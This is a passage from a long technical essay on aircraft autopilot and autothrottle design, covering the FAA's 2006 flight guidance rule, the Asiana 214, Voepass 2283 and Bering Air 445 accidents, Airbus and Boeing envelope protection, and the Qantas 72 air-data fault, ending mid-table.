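Clauses (c) to (e) limit what the rule calls a transient, a disturbance that does not result from the pilots' inputs or the weather. A minor transient may cause some discomfort in the cabin, but the crew can deal with it easily. A significant transient may cause non-fatal injuries, but recovery must not require exceptional skill, alertness or strength. Switching modes or disconnecting in normal conditions may never cause more than a minor transient. Disconnecting after a failure or in severe weather may cause a significant one.

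Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, objected to including injuries in the definition and wanted to leave the judgement to certification specialists. The FAA kept the wording because it matched the definitions manufacturers already used for system failures. According to *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (Federal Register, 2006), which contains the final rule, keeping the wording would make decisions depend less on individual specialists.

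One way to switch modes smoothly is to start the new mode with the elevator command that the old one left. In the TECS equations, the elevator command was K₃B + K₄∫B dt. If the old command is e₀ and the new mode's error is B₀, the designer can set the integral's starting value to

(e₀ − K₃B₀)/K₄

The new command then also starts at e₀, so the elevator doesn't jump. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. Another method sets the new target to the aircraft's present speed or climb rate, so the error starts at zero.

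In 1979, the DC-10 used the second method when it reverted to vertical speed mode. The change was so smooth that the crew could not feel it. Clause (c) therefore removes a possible cue that the mode has changed, so pilots depend more on the display that clause (i) requires.

### Warnings before the autopilot lets go

To test a disconnection, the FAA assumes that the pilot's hands are off the controls. The pilot normally takes less than a second to recognise the upset. In a climb, cruise or descent, the test pilot then waits at least three more seconds before starting to recover. On approach, where pilots watch more closely, the assumed delay is one second.

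These delays don't apply if the aircraft warns the crew beforehand that it is out of trim, which the FAA calls "bark before bite". The pilots can then hold the controls firmly, disconnect the autopilot and retrim. The FAA's circular recommends considering such an alert when an autopilot is holding a sustained roll or pitch command, especially near the limit of its authority.

On China Airlines 006, such an alert might have come about 67 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot, when it had turned the control wheel to its limit. The alert would have warned him that the aircraft needed rudder while the bank was still small. Under the circular, the autopilot should preferably stay engaged when the aircraft is out of trim. If it must disconnect, the alert should come early enough for the crew to disconnect it themselves first.

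The NTSB had also recommended an audible warning when bank or pitch exceeded the autopilot's command limits. The Federal Register attributes it to the 1995 MD-80 accident. The AIN trade press report *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* attributes it to a 1997 event in Michigan, in which an Embraer Brasilia went out of control in icing conditions. AIN's version is more plausible, because the MD-80 reportedly descended too low rather than banking or pitching too far.

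When the autopilot disconnects, clause (j) requires a visual and an audible warning, because a pilot has to take control at once. Disconnecting the autothrottle requires only a caution, because the pilots don't normally need to change thrust immediately. Neither requirement covers an autothrottle that stays engaged but stops holding the airspeed, as the DC-10's did when it reached its thrust limit. In that case, protection depends on the mode display and clause (h).

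### Force on the controls

Manufacturers had often assumed that pilots would disconnect the autopilot before moving the controls, but the MD-11's captain moved them first. He worried that the aircraft would not level off at 24,000 feet, and the first officer tried to slow the descent with the autopilot's pitch wheel. When this seemed to have no effect, the captain began pulling on the control column and then disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft pitched up at 2.3 g and oscillated, injuring four people.

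A worse upset followed in September 1999 on a Dassault Falcon 900B, a Greek government business jet. AIN reports that the system that provides feel in the pitch controls had failed, and that the upset began when the pilot pulled back before disconnecting the autopilot. Seven passengers died, including Greece's deputy foreign minister. AIN says the accident helped prompt the new rule, but the FAA's proposal does not mention the accident.

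Dassault objected to the FAA treating an override as a normal event. The company supported reasonable protection, but stressed that pilots were responsible for knowing the system and following procedures. A member of the working group that helped draft the rule had also wanted to call an override "non-normal", fearing that the FAA and companies applying for certification would otherwise treat it as a normal way to disconnect an autopilot.

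Because the FAA classes an override as a normal event, clause (d) allows it to cause only a minor transient, or jolt. If an override were non-normal, clause (e) would permit a significant transient, with injuries like those on the MD-11. The FAA's choice seems right, because accidents had already shown that pilots push against engaged autopilots despite their training. The agency also did not want to ban overrides, which may be the last resort when a system fails or another aircraft is in the way.

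The circular accepts two designs, and they correspond to the choice between disconnecting and yielding that Nagoya raised:

- The autopilot disconnects under a significant force. The FAA gives 25 pounds (about 111 newtons) as a suitable threshold on some aircraft types outside the approach. This is about a quarter less than the 147 newtons on the Airbus function of 1988. Some aircraft need a higher force during approach, landing and go-around, to avoid accidental disconnections. A pilot who gently bumps the column while getting into the seat should not disconnect the autopilot.
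- The autopilot stays engaged and lets the pilot override it. In this case, even a long push followed by a sudden release must not create a hazard.

With the first design, a pilot might push for a long time with slightly less than the threshold force. The automatic trim should not then oppose the pilot so much that a later disconnection causes a dangerous movement. At Nagoya, this limit would have ruled out the seven degrees of stabiliser movement, however hard the first officer pushed.

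Clause (l) refers to a "potential hazard", a term the FAA deliberately left broad. It includes any aircraft configuration that would become dangerous after one more event, such as the pilot letting go of the controls. The advisory committee's draft had said "unsafe condition", but the FAA already used that term in law when ordering repairs to existing aircraft.

Clause (m) sets similar limits for the autothrottle. A pilot should be able to move the thrust levers with one hand. The autothrottle may then either stay engaged or disconnect, but its response must not change the aircraft's pitch abruptly, which is a particular risk when the engines are under the wings.

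### Three ways to protect airspeed

Clause (h) requires a means of keeping the aircraft within an acceptable margin of its normal speed range. If the aircraft goes outside that range, there must also be a means to stop the system from steering it to an unsafe speed. The proposal had said the system itself "must not" steer it there. Dassault pointed out that this seemed to exclude designs that warn the pilots and leave the correction to them. The FAA had meant to allow such designs, so it changed the wording.

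The FAA's circular accepts any of three responses once the system has detected an unsafe speed and alerted the crew. It does not prescribe one trigger speed. For an aircraft with its flaps set for landing, it accepts 1.13 times the reference stall speed. If a designer had used the same multiple on Aeromexico 945, with its stall speed of about 222 knots, the alert would have come at 251 knots. The three responses would then have led to different results:

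- **Change what the autopilot holds.** The autopilot would have lowered the nose to keep its airspeed, and the DC-10 would have climbed more slowly.
- **Disconnect.** The autopilot would have stopped raising the nose, but the pilots would have had to lower it themselves.
- **Stay in the same mode.** The autopilot would have kept climbing at 1,200 feet per minute. At the average rate of speed loss, the crew would have had nearly a minute and a half before the stall.

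The alert would have come just before the crew idled the engine at about 247 knots, so it might have prevented that mistake too.

The third response is the hardest to justify. The circular says that relying on pilots to watch the airspeed is inadequate, and that standard stall warnings don't always come early enough. An alert helps a pilot who is looking elsewhere, but the 1979 crew misread the shaking that preceded their stall, and neither pilot at Orly reacted to ten seconds of the whooler. For a long climb, switching to airspeed hold is safer because the aircraft stops slowing down even if nobody understands the alert.

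A low-speed alert should include both a sound and a visual signal. When ice raises the speed at which the stall warning operates, speed protection should also begin at a higher speed. This would have mattered on the Newfoundland Dash 8, which probably stalled at a higher speed than normal because of ice. If an aircraft loses speed at high altitude because an engine has failed, the circular also suggests protecting the speed needed to descend on the remaining engines.

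On approach, the autopilot may stay on the descent path while the speed falls to the protection limit. It can then leave the path to hold that speed, disconnect, or stay on the path and let the pilot add thrust. This is close to Lambregts's choice to prioritize the path on the glideslope. In altitude hold, the circular accepts a small overspeed, such as six knots, before the autopilot climbs above its assigned altitude. Reducing thrust comes first because climbing could bring the aircraft into conflict with other traffic.

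The FAA considered requiring an autothrottle "wake-up", in which a disengaged autothrottle starts adding thrust by itself at low speed. However, many aircraft had no autothrottle, and on others the pilots had to arm it by hand so that it could not start on the ground. The FAA thought the function would be difficult and expensive to add to these systems, so it did not require it, though the circular still permits it. The FAA also decided not to require protection against extreme bank, pitch and load, because speed was the main problem in the accidents and these limits belonged more to the aircraft's basic flight controls.

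### Showing which mode is active

The old US rule required a display of the current mode. Clause (i) adds armed modes, transitions and reversions, and does not accept the position of a switch as sufficient indication. According to the circular, the display should show pilots what the system is doing, what it will do next and what its targets are. A new mode should stand out briefly, for example with a box or flashing for ten seconds.

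The Air Inter commission had already found that pilots could miss such a box. The FAA accepts that a display alone may not attract enough attention. It asks manufacturers to consider what would happen if the crew missed a change, and to add an alert where the consequences would be serious. Sustained speed protection needs an alert in addition to the display of any new mode. At Orly, the aircraft exceeded its speed limit for only two seconds, so a designer might not have counted the condition as sustained.

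Some of the guidance is about changing how modes behave so that pilots have less to remember. In the MD-88 simulator case, turning the vertical speed wheel cancelled the level-off. Under the circular, changing the climb rate should not prevent the aircraft from capturing its target altitude. One solution is to block most other vertical modes during the capture unless the pilot changes the target altitude. Altitude hold, go-around and approach modes remain available, so the pilot keeps the most useful ways to end the capture.

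The circular is less firm about which mode the autopilot enters when a pilot engages it. The mode should match the flight director's active mode where possible, as it did on the DC-10 and at Nagoya. Designers should consider whether this could confuse the crew or cause an unintended mode change, but the circular does not explain how to prevent either problem.

### Europe, costs and scope

The FAA wrote the rule with the Joint Aviation Authorities, whose work the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) was taking over. The earlier European rule required a disconnection warning and a display of armed modes. US manufacturers already provided the warning to comply with a more general rule on unsafe conditions. The European authorities proposed to adopt the advisory committee's text unchanged, while the FAA reworded several clauses. Boeing pointed out the differences, but according to the Federal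 Register, the two rules have the same effect, so a manufacturer can certify an aircraft to both at once.

The FAA expected almost all the cost to fall on business jets, because it said larger airliners already met the main requirements. It estimated these costs in dollars:

| Change | Development, per new design | Each aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor for override force | 200,000 | 12,000 |
| Speed protection | 210,000 | 40,000 |
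| Mode displays and alerts | 120,000 | Almost nothing |

The total cost for four new designs was $116.5 million, which implies about 2,200 aircraft. Discounted at 7 per cent a year, the cost was $76.6 million. The FAA valued each catastrophic accident at $40 million and calculated that the rule would pay for itself if it prevented seven of them over 34 years.

The FAA had found four relevant incidents in 20 years, or about seven in 34. The rule would therefore break even only if every such incident would otherwise have been a catastrophe and the rule prevented them all. This is a weak calculation. The FAA also said that business jets had suffered no directly comparable accident in those 20 years, which is hard to reconcile with AIN's account of the Falcon. It may have counted only US accidents or blamed the Falcon accident on the failed feel system. Including the Falcon would have strengthened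 the FAA's case. Even without the Falcon, $52,000 is a small addition to the cost of a jet the FAA valued at $10 million.

The rule applies to new designs of transport aircraft, which include airliners and, according to AIN, business jets with a maximum take-off weight above 12,500 pounds. It does not require owners to modify aircraft already in service. Several of the aircraft that crashed after 2006, including Asiana 214's Boeing 777, were older designs. The rule also does not cover small aircraft, and the FAA declined a request to include helicopters.

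An older design has to comply only if the manufacturer makes a significant change to it. The FAA gives these examples:

- Replacing an analogue autopilot with a digital one is not significant by itself.
- Adding automatic landing for the first time is significant.
- Replacing the autopilot as part of a complete cockpit upgrade may be significant.

Even then, a manufacturer can avoid individual clauses by showing that compliance would be impractical. An upgrade to an aircraft without angle-of-attack sensors does not have to add them for speed protection. The FAA feared that the extra cost would lead owners to keep their old autopilots and miss the other improvements. The concession is reasonable for a single upgrade, but it allows an aircraft to have a new autopilot without full speed protection.

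## Accidents after the rule, 2013 to 2025

Three accidents between July 2013 and February 2025 killed 75 people. In each, the aircraft slowed down and its pilots reacted too late. The 2006 rule did not apply to any of the aircraft, because two were airliners of older design and the third was too small. On a Boeing 777 at San Francisco, the autothrottle stayed engaged but was not controlling the speed. On an ATR 72 in Brazil, the autopilot held altitude while a separate system issued alerts. On a Cessna Caravan in Alaska, the autopilot disconnected when the speed got too low.

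### Asiana 214 and HOLD mode

Asiana Airlines Flight 214 was approaching San Francisco on 6 July 2013 with 307 people on board. Air traffic control had asked the crew to keep 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway. The crew held that speed but descended too slowly, so the 777 was well above the normal 3-degree path at the five-mile point.

The accident summary *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013* reports that the pilot flying selected flight level change mode to descend faster. The crew had already set the target altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, and the aircraft was below 2,000 feet, so the mode began a climb instead. Tarom's A310 had the same problem at Orly in 1994, but there the speed protection had selected the mode.

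The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Moving the levers put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it leaves them where they are. Responsibility for the airspeed had passed from one system to another and then to the pilot:

| Action | Autothrottle mode | What was controlling airspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the mode change | Speed | Autothrottle |
| Pilot selects flight level change | Thrust | Autopilot, using pitch |
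| Pilot disconnects autopilot | Thrust | Pilot |
| Pilot pulls levers to idle | HOLD | Pilot |

Disconnecting the autopilot and pulling back the levers were reasonable ways to stop the unwanted climb. But together with the mode change, these actions left the engines at idle and no automatic system holding the speed, even though the autothrottle was still engaged.

The crew nearly restored speed control by accident. According to slides from the NTSB investigation, the 777's autothrottle returned to speed mode if the autopilot and both flight directors were off. Some pilots used this informally on circling approaches, by switching both flight directors off and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. Boeing's operating and training manuals did not mention the practice. On Flight 214, the pilot flying called for "flight director off", but the two flight directors were never off at the same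 time, so the autothrottle stayed in HOLD.

A design in which the timing of two flight director switches determines whether anything controls the airspeed is hard to defend, because a pilot turning off a flight director has no obvious reason to think about the engines. The DC-10 had a similar weakness in 1979, when pulling out the autothrottle's speed knob could change what the autopilot held constant.

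### The last 500 feet

The 777 dropped through the 3-degree path at about 500 feet, with its engines still at idle and a descent rate of 1,200 feet per minute. At 135 knots, a 3-degree descent needs only about 720 feet per minute. The pilot pulled back to stay on the path, much as an autopilot holding a glideslope would have done, and the aircraft slowed further. The speed was 15 knots below the reference landing speed and still falling, according to AIN's *Asiana 214*.

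The instructor, who was the monitoring pilot, said "sink rate" but did not make the required call at 500 feet. At 90 feet and 110 knots, he called "speed" and pushed the thrust levers forward. An aircraft descending at 1,200 feet per minute loses 90 feet in four and a half seconds, and large jet engines need several seconds to build thrust from idle. The 777 hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three passengers died and 49 people suffered serious injuries, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

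The NTSB gave the probable cause of the Asiana 777 crash as the crew's mismanaged descent, unintended deactivation of the automatic speed control, poor airspeed monitoring and delayed go-around. It listed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot as a contributing factor, and said that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described these systems inadequately. FLYING's *NTSB Blames Asiana 777 Crash on Pilot Actions* also lists pilot fatigue as a contributing factor, and reports that the NTSB made recommendations on both automatic flight systems and pilot training.

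This finding is more balanced than the NTSB's verdict on Aeromexico 945, which cited only the crew. The crew's failure to watch the airspeed is still the most direct explanation, because HOLD would have done no harm if either pilot had pushed the thrust levers forward 20 seconds earlier. But better training on HOLD would have helped only a pilot who noticed that the mode was active.

While writing the 2006 rule, the FAA considered requiring a "wake-up" for disengaged autothrottles at low speed, but decided against it. Flight 214's autothrottle was engaged, so a wake-up that checked only for disengagement would not have activated. To work in that case, the function would have to check whether anything was controlling the speed.

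### Voepass 2283 in altitude hold

On 9 August 2024, Voepass Flight 2283, an ATR 72-500 twin-engined turboprop, was flying from Cascavel to São Paulo's Guarulhos airport with 62 people on board. CENIPA, Brazil's air accident investigation centre, published its final report on 23 July 2026.

For most of the climb, the autopilot was in airspeed hold with a target of 173 knots. At about 15:22 UTC it levelled the aircraft at 17,000 feet and switched to altitude hold, as designed. Ice that built up in the climb would have reduced the climb rate, but once the aircraft was level with its engine settings unchanged, ice reduced the airspeed.

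A computer function called Aircraft Performance Monitoring compared the ATR's speed and drag with the values it calculated for an aircraft without ice. It recorded the following, among other readings:

| Time (UTC) | Airspeed (knots) | Expected airspeed (knots) | Extra drag | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:24:57 | 194 | 206 | 13.3% | Cruise speed low (1st) |
| 15:54:12 | 188 | 205 | 12.5% | Cruise speed low (5th) |
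| 16:00:12 | 196 | 207 | 12.9% | Cruise speed low (6th) |
| 16:18:42 | 191 | 206 | 16.5% | Cruise speed low (8th) |
| 16:19:28 | 185 | 206 | 27% | Degraded performance |
| 16:20:57 | 171 | 206 | 44% | Increase speed |

The speed was low but fluctuated for almost an hour, then fell by 20 knots in two and a quarter minutes. The stall warning activated at 16:21:09.

The loss of speed was gentle enough at first that a small descent would have stopped it. At 16:19:28, the aircraft was losing about 10 knots of indicated airspeed a minute. At 17,000 feet in a standard atmosphere, that is about 13 knots of true airspeed, or 0.11 m/s². The true airspeed was about 124 m/s, so the energy equation gives

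required descent rate = (124/9.81) × 0.11 ≈ 1.4 m/s

or a little under 300 feet per minute. Twice that rate would have regained about 10 knots in a minute. These are rough estimates, and the required rate was rising as ice added drag. But in the 1 minute 42 seconds before the stall warning, a descent of 300 feet per minute would have cost only about 500 feet.

### Ten alerts and a known fault

"Cruise speed low", a blue advisory, meant that the crew should monitor the speed and the icing. "Degraded performance", an amber caution, required them to keep a safe margin above the minimum icing speed, which they had set at 165 knots, and the recommended action was to accelerate to 195. If they could not, the checklist required them to disconnect the autopilot and limit the bank angle. "Increase speed" meant that they should immediately accelerate to at least 195 knots, from memory.

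The cockpit recording contains no response to any of the ten alerts. The "degraded performance" alert came while the crew were talking to air traffic control, which was keeping them at 17,000 feet because of other aircraft below. At 16:20:04, the first officer mentioned a lot of ice and switched on the airframe de-icing boots. The captain said the system wasn't working. The crew continued the descent checklist and never requested an immediate descent or declared an emergency.

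Four seconds after the "increase speed" alert, one of the pilots switched the boots off. CENIPA inferred that the crew had mistaken the alert for another failure of the boots, because both produced the same master caution light and single chime. The boots had already failed during the climb and again at 16:18:58, which made the more urgent speed alert easy to misread.

The same two pilots had responded much better on the previous flight, when they gave up altitude to regain speed, as they also needed to do over São Paulo. In icing at 16,000 feet, the "degraded performance" and "increase speed" alerts came on together, and the speed fell to 161 knots. The pilots asked to descend to 14,000 feet because of the ice, then descended at 1,500 feet per minute in vertical speed mode with the wings level. The alerts stopped about two and a half minutes after they began.

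The pilots gave icing as their reason for descending, so it is impossible to know how much the alerts contributed to that decision. The earlier flight shows that they knew how to recover. On the later flight, a controller was telling them to wait, they had a descent to prepare for, and a personal conversation had distracted them for part of the cruise.

### What happened when the autopilot disconnected

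At 16:20:49, the ATR began a right turn that the controller had cleared. The autopilot was in navigation mode, which banks the aircraft to 27 degrees, but it overshot to 32. A level turn at 32 degrees needs 18 per cent more lift than straight flight, which raises the stall speed by about 9 per cent. Limiting the bank to 15 degrees would have kept the increase in stall speed below 2 per cent, but that limit was available only in heading mode. The autopilot raised the nose further to hold altitude, and the aircraft shook and began to sink.

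The crew first responded to the loss of performance by increasing engine power. Moments later, the angle of attack reached 11.2 degrees, the stickshaker activated and the autopilot disconnected as designed. The autopilot had been using right aileron to maintain the bank. Without that input, the aircraft rolled left at about 40 degrees per second. The roll increased the left wing's angle of attack, and the icy wing stalled about three seconds after the disconnection, with the trim still nose-up. China Airlines 006 also lost an important roll correction when its captain disconnected the autopilot in 1985.

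Recovery was still possible when both pilots pulled back on their control columns instead of pushing. A stick pusher, which moves the column forward to prevent a stall, activated on the captain's side. The first officer pulled against it hard enough to trigger a mechanism, meant for jammed controls, that uncouples the two halves of the elevator. The rudder then swung hard to the right. CENIPA could not tell whether a pilot was pressing the pedal or ice had changed the air forces on the rudder. By 16:21:22, 13 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft could no longer recover. It spun to the ground, killing everyone on board.

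CENIPA concluded that the autopilot's inputs to hold altitude and bank had brought the iced-up aircraft closer to a stall, and that the roll after the autopilot disconnected had caused the stall itself. The contributing factors it listed included the pilots' handling, judgement and coordination, the weather, and the airline's maintenance and flight planning, but not the autopilot. It also criticised the regulator's risk management. It did not determine whether the low priority of the "increase speed" alert had contributed.

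The maintenance failure put the aircraft in severe icing without working de-icing boots. Crews had seen the boots fail on earlier flights but had not recorded it in the technical log. The airline encouraged crews to leave faults out of the log to keep aircraft flying. Recording the fault could have led to a repair, a different aircraft or a lower route. During the climb, the first officer said they would need to fly at 11,000 feet to avoid ice. The crew's weather documents forecast severe icing between 12,000 and 21,000 feet, and the aircraft was not certified to fly in it.

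### Earlier icing accidents on autopilot

An autopilot can hide the effects of ice because the pilots do not feel how much control force it is using. In October 1994, American Eagle Flight 4184, an ATR 72, rolled suddenly and crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, killing 68 people. Ice had formed behind the deicing boots and changed the airflow so much that the force on the ailerons reversed. Because the autopilot was flying, the pilots could not feel the change through the controls before the roll.

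Comair Flight 3272, the Brasilia that went out of control in Michigan in 1997, was also on autopilot as ice accumulated and its speed fell. The autopilot disconnected when the stall warning activated, and the aircraft rolled over. All 29 people on board died.

After Roselawn, ATR enlarged the de-icing boots and changed the ailerons. On Voepass 2283, the ailerons responded normally when the crew tried to level the wings, and CENIPA found no sign of aileron reversal. ATR crews also received the performance monitor, which indicates trouble more directly. European regulators made the monitor compulsory in 2009, after finding that some crews in severe icing either did not recognise the danger or deliberately carried on.

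The regulators had reasoned that the existing procedures were safe if crews followed them. That may have been true of each case they reviewed, but the monitor was added because crews were not following the procedures. It would have been sensible to ask what should happen if crews ignored the monitor too.

### Bering Air 445

On 6 February 2025, a Bering Air Cessna 208B Caravan, a single-engined turboprop, was flying to Nome, Alaska, with a pilot and nine passengers. Both runways at Nome had closed for de-icing, and a controller suggested that the pilot slow down to avoid arriving before they reopened. The NTSB's *In-Flight Loss of Control and Impact with Pack Ice* (2026) describes how he reduced power and the airspeed fell from about 160 knots to 110. He added power and regained 16 knots, but at about 15:19 the speed began falling again.

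At about 99 knots, the aircraft's low airspeed awareness system activated and disconnected the autopilot, as designed. The Caravan was soon descending at 2,000 feet per minute. At 15:19:46, its speed was 89 knots and its nose was 10 to 12 degrees above the horizon. The NTSB attributed the nose-up pitch to the pilot's elevator input. The speed fell to about 70 knots over the next 12 seconds. The aircraft stalled and crashed onto sea ice, killing everyone on board.

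The autopilot was probably in altitude hold when it disconnected. In a podcast on the investigation's public documents, Trescott and Mark (2026) describe the Caravan levelling off at 4,000 feet and then slowing steadily from about 112 knots to 99. Level flight with falling speed fits that mode, but neither their account nor the NTSB's executive summary names it. The NTSB's probable cause does not mention the autopilot.

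The aircraft was in severe icing, including large supercooled droplets that its ice protection was not approved for. The protection kept significant ice off the surfaces it covered, but managing it added to the pilot's workload. The NTSB blamed inadequate airspeed management, the pilot's control inputs and the aircraft's excessive weight. It also faulted Bering Air for routinely flying overweight aircraft and the FAA for failing to notice.

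FLYING's *NTSB focuses on Cessna 208B weight as cause of crash in Alaska* gives a take-off weight of 9,865 pounds, against a limit of 8,807 in icing. Stall speed rises with the square root of weight, so an aircraft 12 per cent too heavy stalls at a speed about 6 per cent higher. The minimum speed for flight in icing was 95 knots, but the Caravan would have needed about 100 knots to have the same margin above the stall at its take-off weight, and perhaps 99 after burning fuel for 40 minutes. The autopilot disconnected at 99 knots, so the pilot probably took over with no margin above the speed the overweight aircraft needed.

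### Warning, disconnecting or changing the target

The three aircraft needed different corrections:

| Flight | What the automation did | How the aircraft could have regained speed |
|---|---|---|
| Asiana 214 | Autothrottle stayed engaged in HOLD | More thrust |
| Voepass 2283 | Autopilot held altitude while alerts sounded, then disconnected at the stall warning | A descent |
| Bering Air 445 | Autopilot disconnected at about 99 knots | More power, a lower nose or both |

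A warning leaves the decision to the pilots, which is useful when only they know why the aircraft is slow, but warnings have a poor record here. Voepass crews often cruised at altitudes where the aircraft could not reach the monitor's expected speed. The "cruise speed low" advisory was accurate, but it came on so often that pilots learned to ignore it.

ATR has since revised the monitor. The new version compares speed with the minimum icing speed and keeps advisories and cautions on for at least 60 seconds after the condition ends, to prevent flickering. In ATR's simulation of Flight 2283, it produced fewer advisories and gave a "degraded performance" caution about 27 minutes earlier than on the actual flight, which would have given the crew a chance to act before they were busy with the descent. But "increase speed" is still only a caution. CENIPA asked European regulators to consider making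 it a warning, and to require crews to accelerate immediately when "degraded performance" appears. Both changes seem worthwhile, especially if the warning also sounds different from the alert for a de-icing fault.

When the autopilot disconnects, it can leave a surprised pilot with a slow aircraft that may also be out of trim. On Voepass 2283, it disconnected in a banked turn, about three seconds before the stall. The ATR's severe icing checklist called for pilots to grip the controls firmly before disconnecting the autopilot themselves, which is much safer. On Bering Air 445, the autopilot disconnected earlier, giving the pilot more time, but he still raised the nose. The Voepass pilots did the same, and CENIPA thought they might have been startled. After the Bering Air accident, the NTSB recommended more training in preventing and recovering from upsets. That could help, but it would be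 better if the autopilot left the pilot with less to recover from.

Changing the autopilot's target would have helped Voepass 2283 most. Switching to its existing airspeed hold at the "degraded performance" alert would have started a gentle descent. The hold would have needed a target of 195 knots, because holding the current speed would have kept the aircraft too slow. The flight did not have clearance to descend, but one of the aircraft restricting its descent was 2,000 feet lower and almost six nautical miles away, so there was room for the first few hundred feet. The controller would also have seen the altitude change and probably asked about it, which might have alerted the crew to the problem.

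Lowering the nose would have given the Caravan's pilot more time. The plane had about 4,000 feet beneath it, and its engine had recently kept it at 160 knots, so the pilot probably had power available. The aircraft was much more likely to survive a brief descent than a stall, although it was reasonable to want to level off at 4,000 feet.

The same solution would have been dangerous on Asiana 214, which was too low to trade height for speed. There the autothrottle needed to resume controlling speed, but doing so as soon as the pilot pulled the levers back would have counteracted his attempt to stop the climb. It could have left the levers at idle until the speed fell to the approach target, then added thrust with a warning. The pilot could still have overridden it by holding the levers or disconnecting it. Designers would have to disable this function for the last few feet, when pilots deliberately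 reduce thrust to land.

An automatic change of target can confuse a crew, as it did at Orly, and it needs a threshold that suits the aircraft's actual weight. The ATR's monitor estimated the current weight from the take-off weight that the crew set on a dial. A similar system could have used the wrong threshold on the Caravan, because Bering Air's pilots tended to under-report weight.

CENIPA cautioned that in severe icing, nobody could guarantee that the angles of attack set for the ATR's stall warning and stick pusher were right. An automatic response in icing should therefore start when the aircraft loses performance, without waiting for the angle of attack to reach its limit. On Voepass 2283, drag passed the monitor's 22 per cent threshold more than two minutes before the stall warning.

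## Limits the pilot can and cannot exceed, 1988 to 2026

On Voepass 2283, both pilots pulled back on their control columns when they should have pushed. Envelope protection can stop an input like that from stalling the aircraft. Airbus introduced it to airliners in 1988 with the A320, whose pilots can't exceed the limits however far they pull the stick. On Boeing's 777, a pilot can exceed a limit by using extra force. The two companies disagree about whether the pilot or the software should have final control. The question became more pressing after false sensor readings led automatic systems on both companies' aircraft to push the nose down in normal flight.

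### Full stick on an Airbus

In the fly-by-wire A320, the pilots' sidesticks send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. A control law is the set of equations the computers use to do this. In normal law, which applies when everything is working, the computers keep the aircraft below a maximum angle of attack and a maximum speed (Airbus, 2023). They also limit the bank to 67 degrees and the load to between −1 and 2.5 g (PlaneFYI, *Fly-by-Wire Systems Explained*). At 2.5 g, the wings produce lift equal to two and a half times the aircraft's weight.

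The bank and load limits fit together, because in a level turn

load in g = 1 / cos(bank angle)

A level turn at 67 degrees therefore needs slightly more than 2.5 g.

When a pilot pulls the stick fully back, the airspeed determines whether the angle-of-attack limit or the load limit applies first. The greatest load the wings can produce, in g, is (V/Vₛ)², where V is the airspeed and Vₛ is the stall speed in level flight. This reaches the 2.5 g load limit at 1.58 times the stall speed. An aircraft that stalls at 120 knots therefore meets the angle-of-attack limit first below about 190 knots and the load limit first above that speed.

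Close to the stall, the stick also starts to control a different quantity, the angle of attack. *Interim Report* (2015), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), describes two thresholds for this angle on the A321, a longer version of the A320. Once the measured angle passes the lower threshold, AlphaProt, the stick position sets a target angle. Pulling the stick fully back sets the target to the higher threshold, AlphaMax. If the pilot lets go, the computers lower the nose until the angle returns to AlphaProt. In an emergency, a pilot can therefore pull the stick all the way back and get nearly all the available lift without judging where the stall begins.

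These protections depend on working computers and good data. After certain failures, the system reverts to alternate law, which lacks some of them. Further failures lead to direct law, which has none. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* lists failed computers, failed air data units and the loss of two hydraulic systems or two engines among the triggers.

### Extra force on a Boeing 777

The 777 is also fly-by-wire, but Aviation Today (1999) describes its limits as "soft". As the pilot approaches one, warnings sound and appear on the displays, and the controls become heavier. If the pilot banks too far, for example, a motor pushes the control wheel back towards level, but the pilot can overpower it. Boeing wanted pilots to know that they were leaving the normal envelope, but did not want to stop them.

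The best argument for soft limits is that designers can't foresee every emergency. An airliner's structure has a 50 per cent margin above its 2.5 g design load, so it could probably withstand about 3.8 g. A pilot diving towards a mountain might want all of it. The height lost in pulling out of a shallow dive is roughly

V²(1 − cos θ) / (g(n − 1))

where V is the speed in metres per second, θ is the dive angle and n is the load in g. At 150 m/s in a 20-degree dive, the aircraft loses about 300 feet at 2.5 g and about 160 feet at 3.8 g. The extra load saves 140 feet.

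However, this aircraft is descending at about 170 feet per second, so a pilot who hesitates for one second loses more height than the extra load would save. The best argument for Airbus's approach is that a pilot who knows the computers won't exceed the limit can pull fully back at once, while a pilot without that protection has to pull carefully to avoid stalling or breaking the aircraft.

Critics of hard limits often cite China Airlines 006, whose crew exceeded 5 g while recovering from a dive. But the crew levelled off well above the ocean, so a gentler recovery may well have been possible. A bank limit might also have kept the 747 from rolling over in the first place.

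Hard limits have a clear advantage when the crew is unaware of the problem. On 20 July 2012, the crew of an Air France A321 approaching Paris did not notice that their speed was falling. The high angle-of-attack protection activated, and the aircraft suffered no damage, according to BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014). Soft limits rest on the assumption that a pilot who uses extra force has a good reason, but the Voepass first officer had none when he pulled against the stick pusher.

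### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. Three air data inertial reference units supplied its flight control computers with speed, altitude, attitude and angle of attack. *In-flight upset* (2011), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), reports that one unit began sending brief false values, or spikes. The autopilot disconnected, and the captain flew by hand while false stall and overspeed warnings sounded. Two minutes later, the aircraft suddenly pitched down.

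For angle of attack, the computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2. Airbus had avoided the median of all three because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the fuselage, and in a sideslip both could be wrong in the same way. The computers dealt with bad readings as follows:

1. If unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, they kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
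2. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected the unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
3. After the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next average without comparing it with the median.

This handled almost every kind of false reading, but not two spikes 1.2 seconds apart:

| Time after first spike | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spike | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
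| Under 1 s | Back to normal | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 s | 50.6°, second spike | 2.3° | 26° |
| After second spike | Back to normal | 2.3° | Falling gradually to 2.3° |

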